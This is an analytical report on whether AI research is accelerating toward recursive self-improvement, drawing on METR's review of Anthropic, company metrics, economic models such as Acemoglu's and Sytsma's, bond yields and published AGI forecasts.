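Nobody can observe λ/β directly, but during steady growth it equals the growth rate of A divided by that of R. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have roughly tripled each year, which makes the ratio 1. They measure capability with Epoch's index, on a scale where c is about 6.5. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency therefore adds about 15 index points, roughly what the best models gain in a year. With these values, the loop sustains itself only if s is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra index point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

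Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on s, the productivity gain per point, so they estimated it roughly from two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although the gain per point seems to be increasing.

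That conclusion is sensitive to how fast A has been growing, which is hard to measure because companies stopped publishing the compute behind their models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that run from 3 to 10 times a year. If R triples each year, those estimates give very different thresholds:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | λ/β | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
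| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9% and the conclusion reverses. Other errors would have the opposite effect. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower λ/β and raise the threshold. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the nine economists behind the calculation, describe it in a note for METR (2026) as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

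### How scarce compute holds the loop back

The threshold calculation uses one value of s, but s could fall as models improve. Testing an idea for a better training method requires training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and nearly all the rest went to experiments. If a thousand AI researchers had to share the chips that once served a hundred people, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested. Smarter AI researchers would then help only by choosing better experiments or learning more from each one. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate from the companies' spending how far skill can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

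Training compute can also slow progress. Efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for big models and 1.5 for small ones, which suggests that many new methods help only at scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the level of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms don't raise capability until the company gets more chips.

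People can be the bottleneck too. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast while people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then takes 28 days, 8 for the AI's share and 20 for the people's, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. If the AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, a fivefold gain. To make the whole project ten times as fast with the AI's share taking 8 days, the company would have to cut the people's share from 20 days to two.

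Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic encountered a clear example when Claude began producing so much code that human review became the constraint. The calculation can underestimate the overall speedup, though, because people may reorganise the work. Those who no longer write code can review it, and models can take over some of the reviewing.

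The acceleration can also be narrow, because AI needs only the skills that improve algorithms to speed up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because a program can check those skills more easily than most others. A forecaster could therefore expect an automated coder soon and AGI, by the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, much later without contradiction.

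### Anthropic's figures about itself

*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code by the company's own count, up from less than 5% before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. The share of lines is a poor guide to speed, because Claude gets credit for every line of a change it writes in a minute, even if an engineer spent the morning deciding what to change.

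Anthropic also found that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Tom's Hardware notes that the company calls lines of code a poor proxy for output and admits that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain. Thomas Kwa of METR calculates that if the figure is sound, and each line is as good as before and no wordier, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done (Kwa 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree, and he says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The assumption about quality is weak because models can easily write long code, so some of the extra lines are probably padding that a person would have left out.

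Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, which involves deciding what to try. To test models on research, Anthropic took 129 moments from real projects and compared the researcher's next step with a model's proposal. Mythos Preview's proposal was better 64% of the time, against 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, which favours the models, so the 64% does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the staff. The rise from 50% is more informative if the models faced the same moments.

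The broadest of these measures is the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which the company introduced in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reviewed Slack messages and other work records and graded the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls AI "leading", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, no person is in the loop. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

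Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. The index could also rise without any work moving from people to machines. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. If many of them carried out checks that nobody would have paid a person to do, they would increase the share of work that AI leads.

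Even an accurate index would not measure the speed of research. If the 26% were a share of the time researchers used to spend working, and Claude now did that work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before. A bigger speed-up would have to come from the work that people still direct closely.

Asking staff how much faster they work avoids that problem but introduces others. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged its staff survey to be little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI made experienced programmers less productive. Anthropic's later survey about Mythos Preview had only 18 respondents. In May 2026 the writer Benjamin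 Todd examined that survey in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and concluded that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not enough to explain how good Mythos was.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence came six months later. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal records and interviewed its researchers. They saw measures of training, the compute that each area of training used, and test results for unreleased models. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main result, which is that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

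In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety and capability document Anthropic published with the model) had reported no sustained twofold acceleration. According to Zvi, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's result is higher, but its range includes 1.5, so the two are compatible. They don't show a rise from 1.5 to 2 in six weeks, because different people made the estimates from different evidence.

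METR's result also looks inconsistent with the Epoch index, on which the best public score has risen at a steady rate since 2024. This is partly because Anthropic's newest models were not public. Zvi writes that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The Epoch index also tracks the best model from any company, and one company can speed up without the overall frontier speeding up as much.

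It is harder to be sure that AI caused the acceleration. By Todd's account, Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first quarter of 2026, so hiring more people and renting more chips could also have sped up its work. METR saw the figures for training compute and still attributed most of the speed-up to AI, but outsiders cannot check how it separated the causes. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary, includes METR's warning that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details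 were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

The result is still worth taking seriously because METR was free to reach its own conclusions and, according to Zvi, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Wishful thinking is therefore a less likely explanation than it would be for a company's figures about itself.

However, a doubling does not show that the loop has passed its threshold. In the equation, if research effort doubles once (with λ at 1) and then stays level, the growth of A also doubles, then falls back as ideas get harder to find. Self-sustaining acceleration would require the pace to keep rising by more than the extra staff and chips could explain. METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, so a continued rise is plausible. But METR has published only one estimate of the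 pace, which is not enough to establish a trend.

### OpenAI's claim and tests by outsiders

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose this definition and measured the system itself. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, so the word "intern" is fair.

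The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on these agents rose from near zero in February to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026). Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, which is comparable to the cost of hiring another member of staff. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when employees gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. But the chart measures spending, not how much work the agents get done. A company that expects agents to become useful might spend this much before they are, and staff who don't pay the bill have little reason to economise.

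Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's data much less favourably, finding that success on the company's real research tasks was flat in 2026 while scores on public tests rose. The finding depends on his adjustments to the data. Research could also be getting faster despite a flat success rate, because a model that often fails can still save time if its attempts use few resources and people can spot the failures quickly.

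In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used questions from unpublished papers, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two projects without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on one of the projects. Two projects is a small sample, and the judges may have been stricter because they already had their own answers. Still, the result resembles METR's finding that models could carry out technical work but could not design a useful new evaluation.

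METR's test on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, helps explain why some results look spectacular and others poor. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% gain took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. The Decoder reports that METR gave six models the already optimised program and up to $10,000 each to spend, and that they made only small contributions. Yet on Anthropic's internal test of speeding up training code, Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

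*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers a way to reconcile such results. It compares an agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples, which may clear the low branches quickly and leave the high ones to people. Anthropic's test probably had many easy improvements left to find, since a person could quadruple the speed in a day. On NanoGPT, people had already found most of them. If research as a whole is like this, the present speed-up could come from easy improvements that will soon run out. However, each new model may be able to make harder improvements, and METR's November evidence from Anthropic is newer than the NanoGPT test and covers real work across a whole company.

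### Whether anyone claims full recursive self-improvement

As of early December 2026, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had claimed full recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote at the end of November that today's AI cannot do it but may be able to in the near future, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick claimed only "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

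Headlines about AI self-improvement often suggest more than is happening because the term has several meanings. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill found that some people use it whenever models help build models, some only when that feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some only for a fully autonomous process. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Amodei wrote in September that self-improvement was already "starting to happen" across the industry, though not yet autonomously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he now calls for legal speed limits that would prevent fully autonomous self-improvement.

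McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic's index is consistent with that conclusion. Full recursive self-improvement would put all of the company's research at AL5, but Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes Anthropic as saying Claude was "not operating fully autonomously for any measured subset" of it.

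## Reading the economic evidence

If AI has begun to speed up research inside Anthropic, the effects should eventually reach the rest of the economy. How soon they do depends on the milestone. A superhuman AI researcher could exist in one company's data centres while office work elsewhere changed little. Even AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it might not affect economic statistics at first, because the definition allows it to cost up to five times as much as a person.

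Economic figures would also change at different times. Korinek lists four kinds of sign that AGI is approaching: research breakthroughs, new products, use of AI across the economy, and financial markets. Investors act on what they expect, so spending, share prices and interest rates can change years before AGI exists. Profits, productivity and employment change only after firms put it to use. So far, spending and revenue have grown as they might before AGI, while profits and output look more like what one would expect in the early years of a useful tool.

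### Revenue and capital spending

OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects a recent period's income over a full year, was $6 billion in 2024 and passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. Citing unnamed sources, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* in September 2026 that the figure had more than tripled again. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

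Together that is about $135 billion a year, a little under 1% of the roughly $15 trillion that American employers spend on pay and benefits. AI's share of the work could be larger, because a system priced at a tenth of a worker's wage does ten dollars' worth of work for each dollar of revenue. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal all American pay and benefits in a little over four years. Either revenue growth slows a great deal before then, or AI takes over so much work that the change is obvious.

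Revenue is modest evidence that AGI is near. Customers keep paying for the models and are buying more of them, so the models must be useful. But an excellent coding tool could earn the same revenue without being able to run a project for a year.

Capital spending is evidence of what executives believe. Tom's Hardware, citing figures the Financial Times compiled after first-quarter results, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. If equipment lasts five years, $725 billion of it loses about $145 billion in value each year. That loss, which excludes the cost of electricity, is more than OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. The comparison is rough because the four companies also use their data centres for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, and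 the buildings last much longer than the chips. Still, the companies are clearly counting on much more AI revenue than exists today.

A company might spend heavily on AI computing without expecting AGI, because it expects good tools to sell well or fears losing customers to a rival with more chips. Executives at AI companies may know more than outsiders about unreleased models, so their confidence deserves some weight. Whatever they believe, the spending also makes AGI more likely by paying for the compute that research needs.

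Large markets for AI could exist without large gains for the firms that buy it. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), an assessment of whether AI is a financial bubble, separates steps that investors often treat as one. A task may be exposed to AI without anyone adopting AI for it, adoption may not raise productivity, and higher productivity may not benefit shareholders.

### Adoption, profits and software output

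The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share saying yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would be using AI by about early 2031. The survey records only whether a firm uses AI at all, so it measures the speed of adoption but counts a shop that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot the same as a bank that has handed its back office over to AI.

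McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. If agents could already replace employees at lower cost, more firms would probably have reported an effect, so the finding is weak evidence against the claim that AGI has already arrived. It is much weaker evidence about whether AGI is near, because competition can lead firms to pass savings on to customers, and because the question doesn't measure whether the firms that do report an effect are gaining more than before.

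Flat profits could mean that firms are slow to reorganise or that AI systems can't do the work. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes two tests which suggest that the systems' limitations were part of the reason in early 2026. GDPval, from OpenAI, uses tasks from 44 occupations that take professionals seven hours on average. On 220 of these tasks, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a person's 83% of the time. The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects that take people several days. The best system, a version of Claude Opus 4.6, matched the human standard on only 4.17% of them. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores are out of date. The gap between them is still informative, because a firm saves far less if someone has to divide every project into seven-hour pieces and combine the results.

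AI should have changed output first in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code is perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. If that third becomes 2.8 times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes about 1.27 times as fast, which is close to the 30% rise in releases. The match is partly luck, because more coding activity is not the same as faster coding, but it shows that both findings can be right.

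This result is the best economic evidence against using coding speed to measure how near AGI is. It is only weak evidence against the prospect of an automated coder, because the same bottleneck would remain even if coding were automated. The flat downloads are harder to interpret, because the extra software may be poor or people may have no time to use more of it.

AI may have reduced employment among young workers. Tawil cites a Stanford study from November 2025 which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's update of August 2026 puts the gap at 19%. They found no widespread displacement, and other researchers dispute how much AI has affected the labour market at all. An effect confined to beginners is more consistent with tools that do junior tasks under supervision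 than with systems that can do whole jobs.

### The argument that AI is normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would change the economy over decades. They also class electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term allows for large effects. They argue that powerful technologies change economies in stages, and that a breakthrough in the first stage does little to speed up the last.

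In his keynote speech *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) describes four stages. First, the models improve. Next, developers turn them into products, such as coding agents. Individuals then try the products and learn what they are good for. Finally, organisations and laws adapt. He expects this last stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun, even in software.

Narayanan's main precedent is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced only the engine with an electric one, which didn't work well. The large gains came from moving power to wherever the work needed it and rearranging the factory around the assembly line. That took about 40 years, because owners also had to change how they hired and trained people. Narayanan thinks businesses that try to slot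 AI agents into existing jobs are making the same mistake.

He also argues that the systems are less dependable than their scores suggest. As METR's results for GPT-5 showed, an average score can hide large differences between tasks. A firm can give an agent the tasks it always completes, but if the agent might fail at any task on any day, the firm has to check all its work. Narayanan's team tested models that three companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability, which includes consistency and a model's ability to recognise its own mistakes, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

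Narayanan points out that employment of radiologists has grown despite predictions that the job would disappear, and that employment of translators has stayed roughly stable although machine translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago. These cases are good evidence against assuming that automating one task will eliminate a job, but they are weaker evidence about AGI, which by definition would do most of the job's other tasks too.

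The argument that AI is a normal technology does not depend on slow progress in the models. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) tells readers who adopted this view because GPT-5 disappointed them that they may have misunderstood it. An earlier essay, which Narayanan and Kapoor summarise in *At a glance*, denies that any capability threshold will have sudden effects. Narayanan agrees that AGI is already here in one sense, because existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without further improvement. He therefore rejects the idea that the first country to reach some milestone will collect the economic rewards, and thinks they will go to whoever adopts AI well. That would favour policies that help firms use AI over policies that help one laboratory finish first.

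### Whether research could outrun adoption

The best reply is that, although most firms adopt new technology slowly, AI companies could automate their own research long before an insurance company reorganises its claims department. An AI laboratory already has the models, the code, the chips and staff who know how to use them, and it can test many ideas without involving customers or regulators. The two slowest of Narayanan's stages almost disappear when the developer and the customer are the same company. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires the essay, gives recursive self-improvement as the main reason it might be wrong.

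METR's November 2026 findings at Anthropic strengthen the reply. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR attributed about 80% of the company's speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio also notes that Anthropic commissioned the work and that METR has close ties to the industry. Even so, a laboratory where AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress can exist in an economy where 22% of firms use AI, so the Census figure is almost no evidence about when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

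Narayanan thinks that a company might achieve some form of self-improvement within a year, but he denies that this would quickly transform the economy. AI is best at work that a program can check, so he expects self-improvement to yield gains in speed and efficiency before it yields creativity. Many important results also depend on slow processes in the outside world. A new medical treatment, for example, can need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, no matter how clever its designer is. The feedback from self-improvement may also be too weak to sustain itself. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger, though he wrote before METR published its findings.

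The two sides are partly answering different questions. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of mass unemployment or explosive growth within a few years, but a poor reason to doubt that AI research could speed up or that a model could threaten computer networks, since neither requires ordinary firms to change.

Better models could also shorten the adoption stage. Narayanan lists reliability, connections to existing systems, tacit professional knowledge and regulation as barriers, and says that laboratories will not solve them. That seems right for regulation but less convincing for reliability and connecting systems, which are technical problems that a much better model might help solve. New firms could also build themselves around AI from the start, without having to reorganize existing operations. Transformation could then take one decade instead of four, which would still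 be much slower than the release of new models.

### Acemoglu's task-based estimate

To plan a budget, a government has to turn these arguments into growth rates, but nobody has a tested way to do it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that models linking AI capability to economic change lack validated parameters, and that it is difficult even to estimate how AI's coding ability affects programmers' productivity.

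The economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives one of the best-known low estimates. It rests on a result called Hulten's theorem, which for small changes can be written as:

productivity gain ≈ share of GDP from the tasks AI takes on × average cost saving in those tasks

If electricity is 5% of a firm's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the firm's total costs fall by 0.5%. Acemoglu applied the same arithmetic to AI. He took about 20% of tasks to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms could profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. He put the average cost saving on those tasks at about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade. He thought this was probably too high because the early evidence came from easy tasks.

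Each of these assumptions now looks doubtful. The 20% comes from a study of what language models could do in 2023, before agents could carry out long tasks by themselves. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a custom system. Now one general model can serve many purposes. The cost-saving estimate comes from experiments with early chatbots that helped people write and answer customers. The first row of the table uses Acemoglu's inputs, and the other rows illustrate what happens when those inputs change.

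| Tasks exposed | Share profitable to automate | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| 20% | 80% | 15% | 2.4% | 0.24 points |
| 50% | 80% | 30% | 12% | 1.1 points |

The gain in the last row is at least sixteen times Acemoglu's estimate and would be a very good decade for a rich country. Evidence that firms are adopting slowly supports his low figure for profitable automation, even if the technology has improved beyond what his other inputs assume. But the formula cannot produce runaway growth with any inputs like these, because it treats the gain as a one-off fall in costs and leaves out new products and faster research.

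### What happens when machines replace labour

Korinek's formula, which adds machines to the supply of labour, leads to much higher growth. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research institute RAND, puts numbers on this idea by comparing two imagined worlds from 2025 to 2045. In one, AI remains a tool that makes human researchers 10% to 90% more productive. In the other, AI agents can replace people in both production and research. Output in the world with agents is:

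Y = K^α × [A × (L + ωN)]^(1−α)

K, A and L are capital, technology and human workers, as in Korinek's formula, and N is the number of AI agents. The value ω is how much work one agent does relative to one person, which Sytsma sets between 1 and 10. Capital's share, α, is 0.35. Doubling the combined supply of people and agents would raise output by about 57% if nothing else changed. The number of agents grows with the stock of computing equipment, which gets cheaper every year, and agents that work as researchers also raise A.

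Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| World | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| AI as tools | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| AI as agents | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

The mean gap in annual growth between tools and agents is 3.8 percentage points. Sytsma writes that this gap would make the economy with agents "nearly four times larger" by 2045, but elsewhere he gives three times and 3.6 times. His results table gives an average ratio of 3.55. However, 3.8 points a year compounds to about 2.1 times over twenty years, and the median growth rates compound to about 1.65 times.

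The likely explanation is that a few runs grow enormously. Suppose nine runs have a gap of 2.5 points and a tenth has a gap of 15.5, for a mean of 3.8. After twenty years, the economies with agents are about 1.6 times as large as their counterparts with tools in the first nine runs, and about 18 times as large in the tenth. The average ratio is about 3.3, twice the ratio in nine of the ten runs. So 3.55 can be a correct average of the simulations, even though a 3.8-point gap doesn't compound to that figure. A treasury that wants a typical outcome from this model should use 1.65 and treat 3.55 as a sign of how extreme the best cases are.

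The spread comes mostly from two inputs. Sytsma varies the number of agents a given amount of compute can run by a factor of a thousand, and the share of GDP spent on compute from 0.3% to 10%. The 0.3% was meant to match spending in 2025. The $725 billion that four companies planned to spend in 2026 is about 2.4% of an American GDP of roughly $30 trillion. Some of that money goes abroad or into things other than compute, but investment is already well above the bottom of the range. The number of agents per unit of compute is still close to a guess. In about 2% of runs, agents were so few and inefficient that the economy with tools grew faster than the one with agents.

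Most of the extra growth appears only when agents make up more than 90% of researchers, because until then new ideas get harder to find about as quickly as the agents can help. Sytsma describes his two worlds as extremes, not predictions. He assumes that agents are safe, meet no resistance, and substitute perfectly for people. Studies of existing AI more often find that it complements human workers, in which case the human workforce would still limit growth.

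Acemoglu's and Sytsma's results are compatible. In Sytsma's model, AI tools add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, close to the 0.10 to 0.16 points he attributes to Acemoglu. The large difference between their results comes from assuming agents that can do everything a worker does, so neither model is evidence about when such agents will exist.

### Whether interest rates reveal a forecast

In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a way to read investors' expectations from real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. A standard equation for this is:

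r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. If θ is 1, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds one percentage point to the real rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that a serious risk of extinction should raise rates as well, because people who may not live to spend their savings save less. Rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to go very well or very badly. Because long-term real rates were low in 2023, the three economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI any time soon.

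Ten-year inflation-protected American government bonds yielded around 2% after inflation in 2025, up from about minus 1% in 2021. Most of that increase came in 2022, while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation and before ChatGPT was released at the end of the year. These bonds also yielded about 2% in the mid-2000s, when few investors were thinking about AGI.

Bond yields are good evidence against a widespread conviction that explosive growth is coming, but they can't be used to tell whether investors put the chance at 5% or 20%. If investors were sure that growth would soon jump from 2% to Sytsma's 5.8%, the equation implies that real rates should rise by 3.8 points, to nearly 6%. If they thought the chance was 20%, rates should rise by only about 0.8 points, and government deficits or a change in central bank policy can easily move rates that much.

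A rise in real rates would be hard to interpret too. Technology companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres push rates up even if they expect to sell only good tools, not AGI. Workers who fear that AI will replace them may save more, which pushes rates down just when AGI looks close. If most of the gains went to a few owners, everyone else would have no reason to borrow against higher future income. Investors may also be wrong, as forecasters have often been about AI.

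Share prices give a more optimistic signal. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic aimed for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public in November 2026, about 21 times its annualised revenue in July. Investors might pay that because they expect AGI, or because they expect the company to sell very profitable tools in an economy growing at 2% a year.

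## Combining the forecasts into one set of probabilities

Market prices don't give a usable date for AGI, so a government has to rely on dates stated by forecasters, which run from 2027 to 2098. Much of that spread arises because the forecasts were made at different times, under different assumptions, and about different milestones. Once a reader corrects for this, AI that can do most skilled intellectual work looks quite possible by the end of 2030, though probably less likely than not.

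### What the laboratories expect

In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be broadly better than almost all people at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027". Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts this claim with slower outside forecasts. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw about a 30% chance of full recursive self-improvement by 2027 and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028. Recursive self-improvement could come before or after AGI. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a target rather than a probability estimate.

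Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has quickly shortened his estimate of when AGI will arrive. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he said in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years away, suggested around 2030 in May, and by October expected it in 2028 or 2029. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that other outlets give different earlier figures, so exactly how his estimate changed is disputed. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he proposes training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which hardly any skilled person could do.

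His colleague Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November 2026. Inc. Russia links the change to a run of scientific results, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that an Anthropic mathematician produced with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it passed an outside specialist's technical tests within a week. The institute that offers a prize for the problem has not yet accepted it. If the proof holds up, it will be strong evidence of AI's ability in mathematics, but much weaker evidence of its ability to do work that no program can check.

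### What outside forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project's main forecast is of when AI will reach its automated coder milestone. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had grown faster than they expected, and Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need.

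In its next update, the AI Futures Project added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. If u is the current speed-up, U is the speed-up at which AI could replace the coders, and the gain above 1 doubles every T months, then:

months remaining = T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

The gain from AI is the speed-up minus 1, so it is zero when AI gives no help. Kokotajlo estimates a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, and a required speed-up of 20. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, that gives spring 2028. The date would be about a year later if AI had made coders only 1.2 times as fast by mid-2026, and almost two years later if the doubling time were 10 months.

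The five-month figure depends heavily on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That implies a doubling time of about two months, which Kokotajlo lengthened to allow for an unusually strong model and for colleagues' more cautious views. Extrapolating time horizons, coding speed and company revenue gave the forecasters similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent studies would give, because all three methods extend the same few years of rapid growth and the same people chose the inputs. The forecasters say they may have leaned towards numbers that confirmed their views. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%.

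Metaculus's forecasters were less optimistic about a general system. On the site's July 2026 list, the median forecast was August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the harder milestone.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results. The researchers gave an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. They gave the same chance of every occupation being automated by 2098. AI Impacts published these results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. Only 10% of those invited responded, and people at frontier companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

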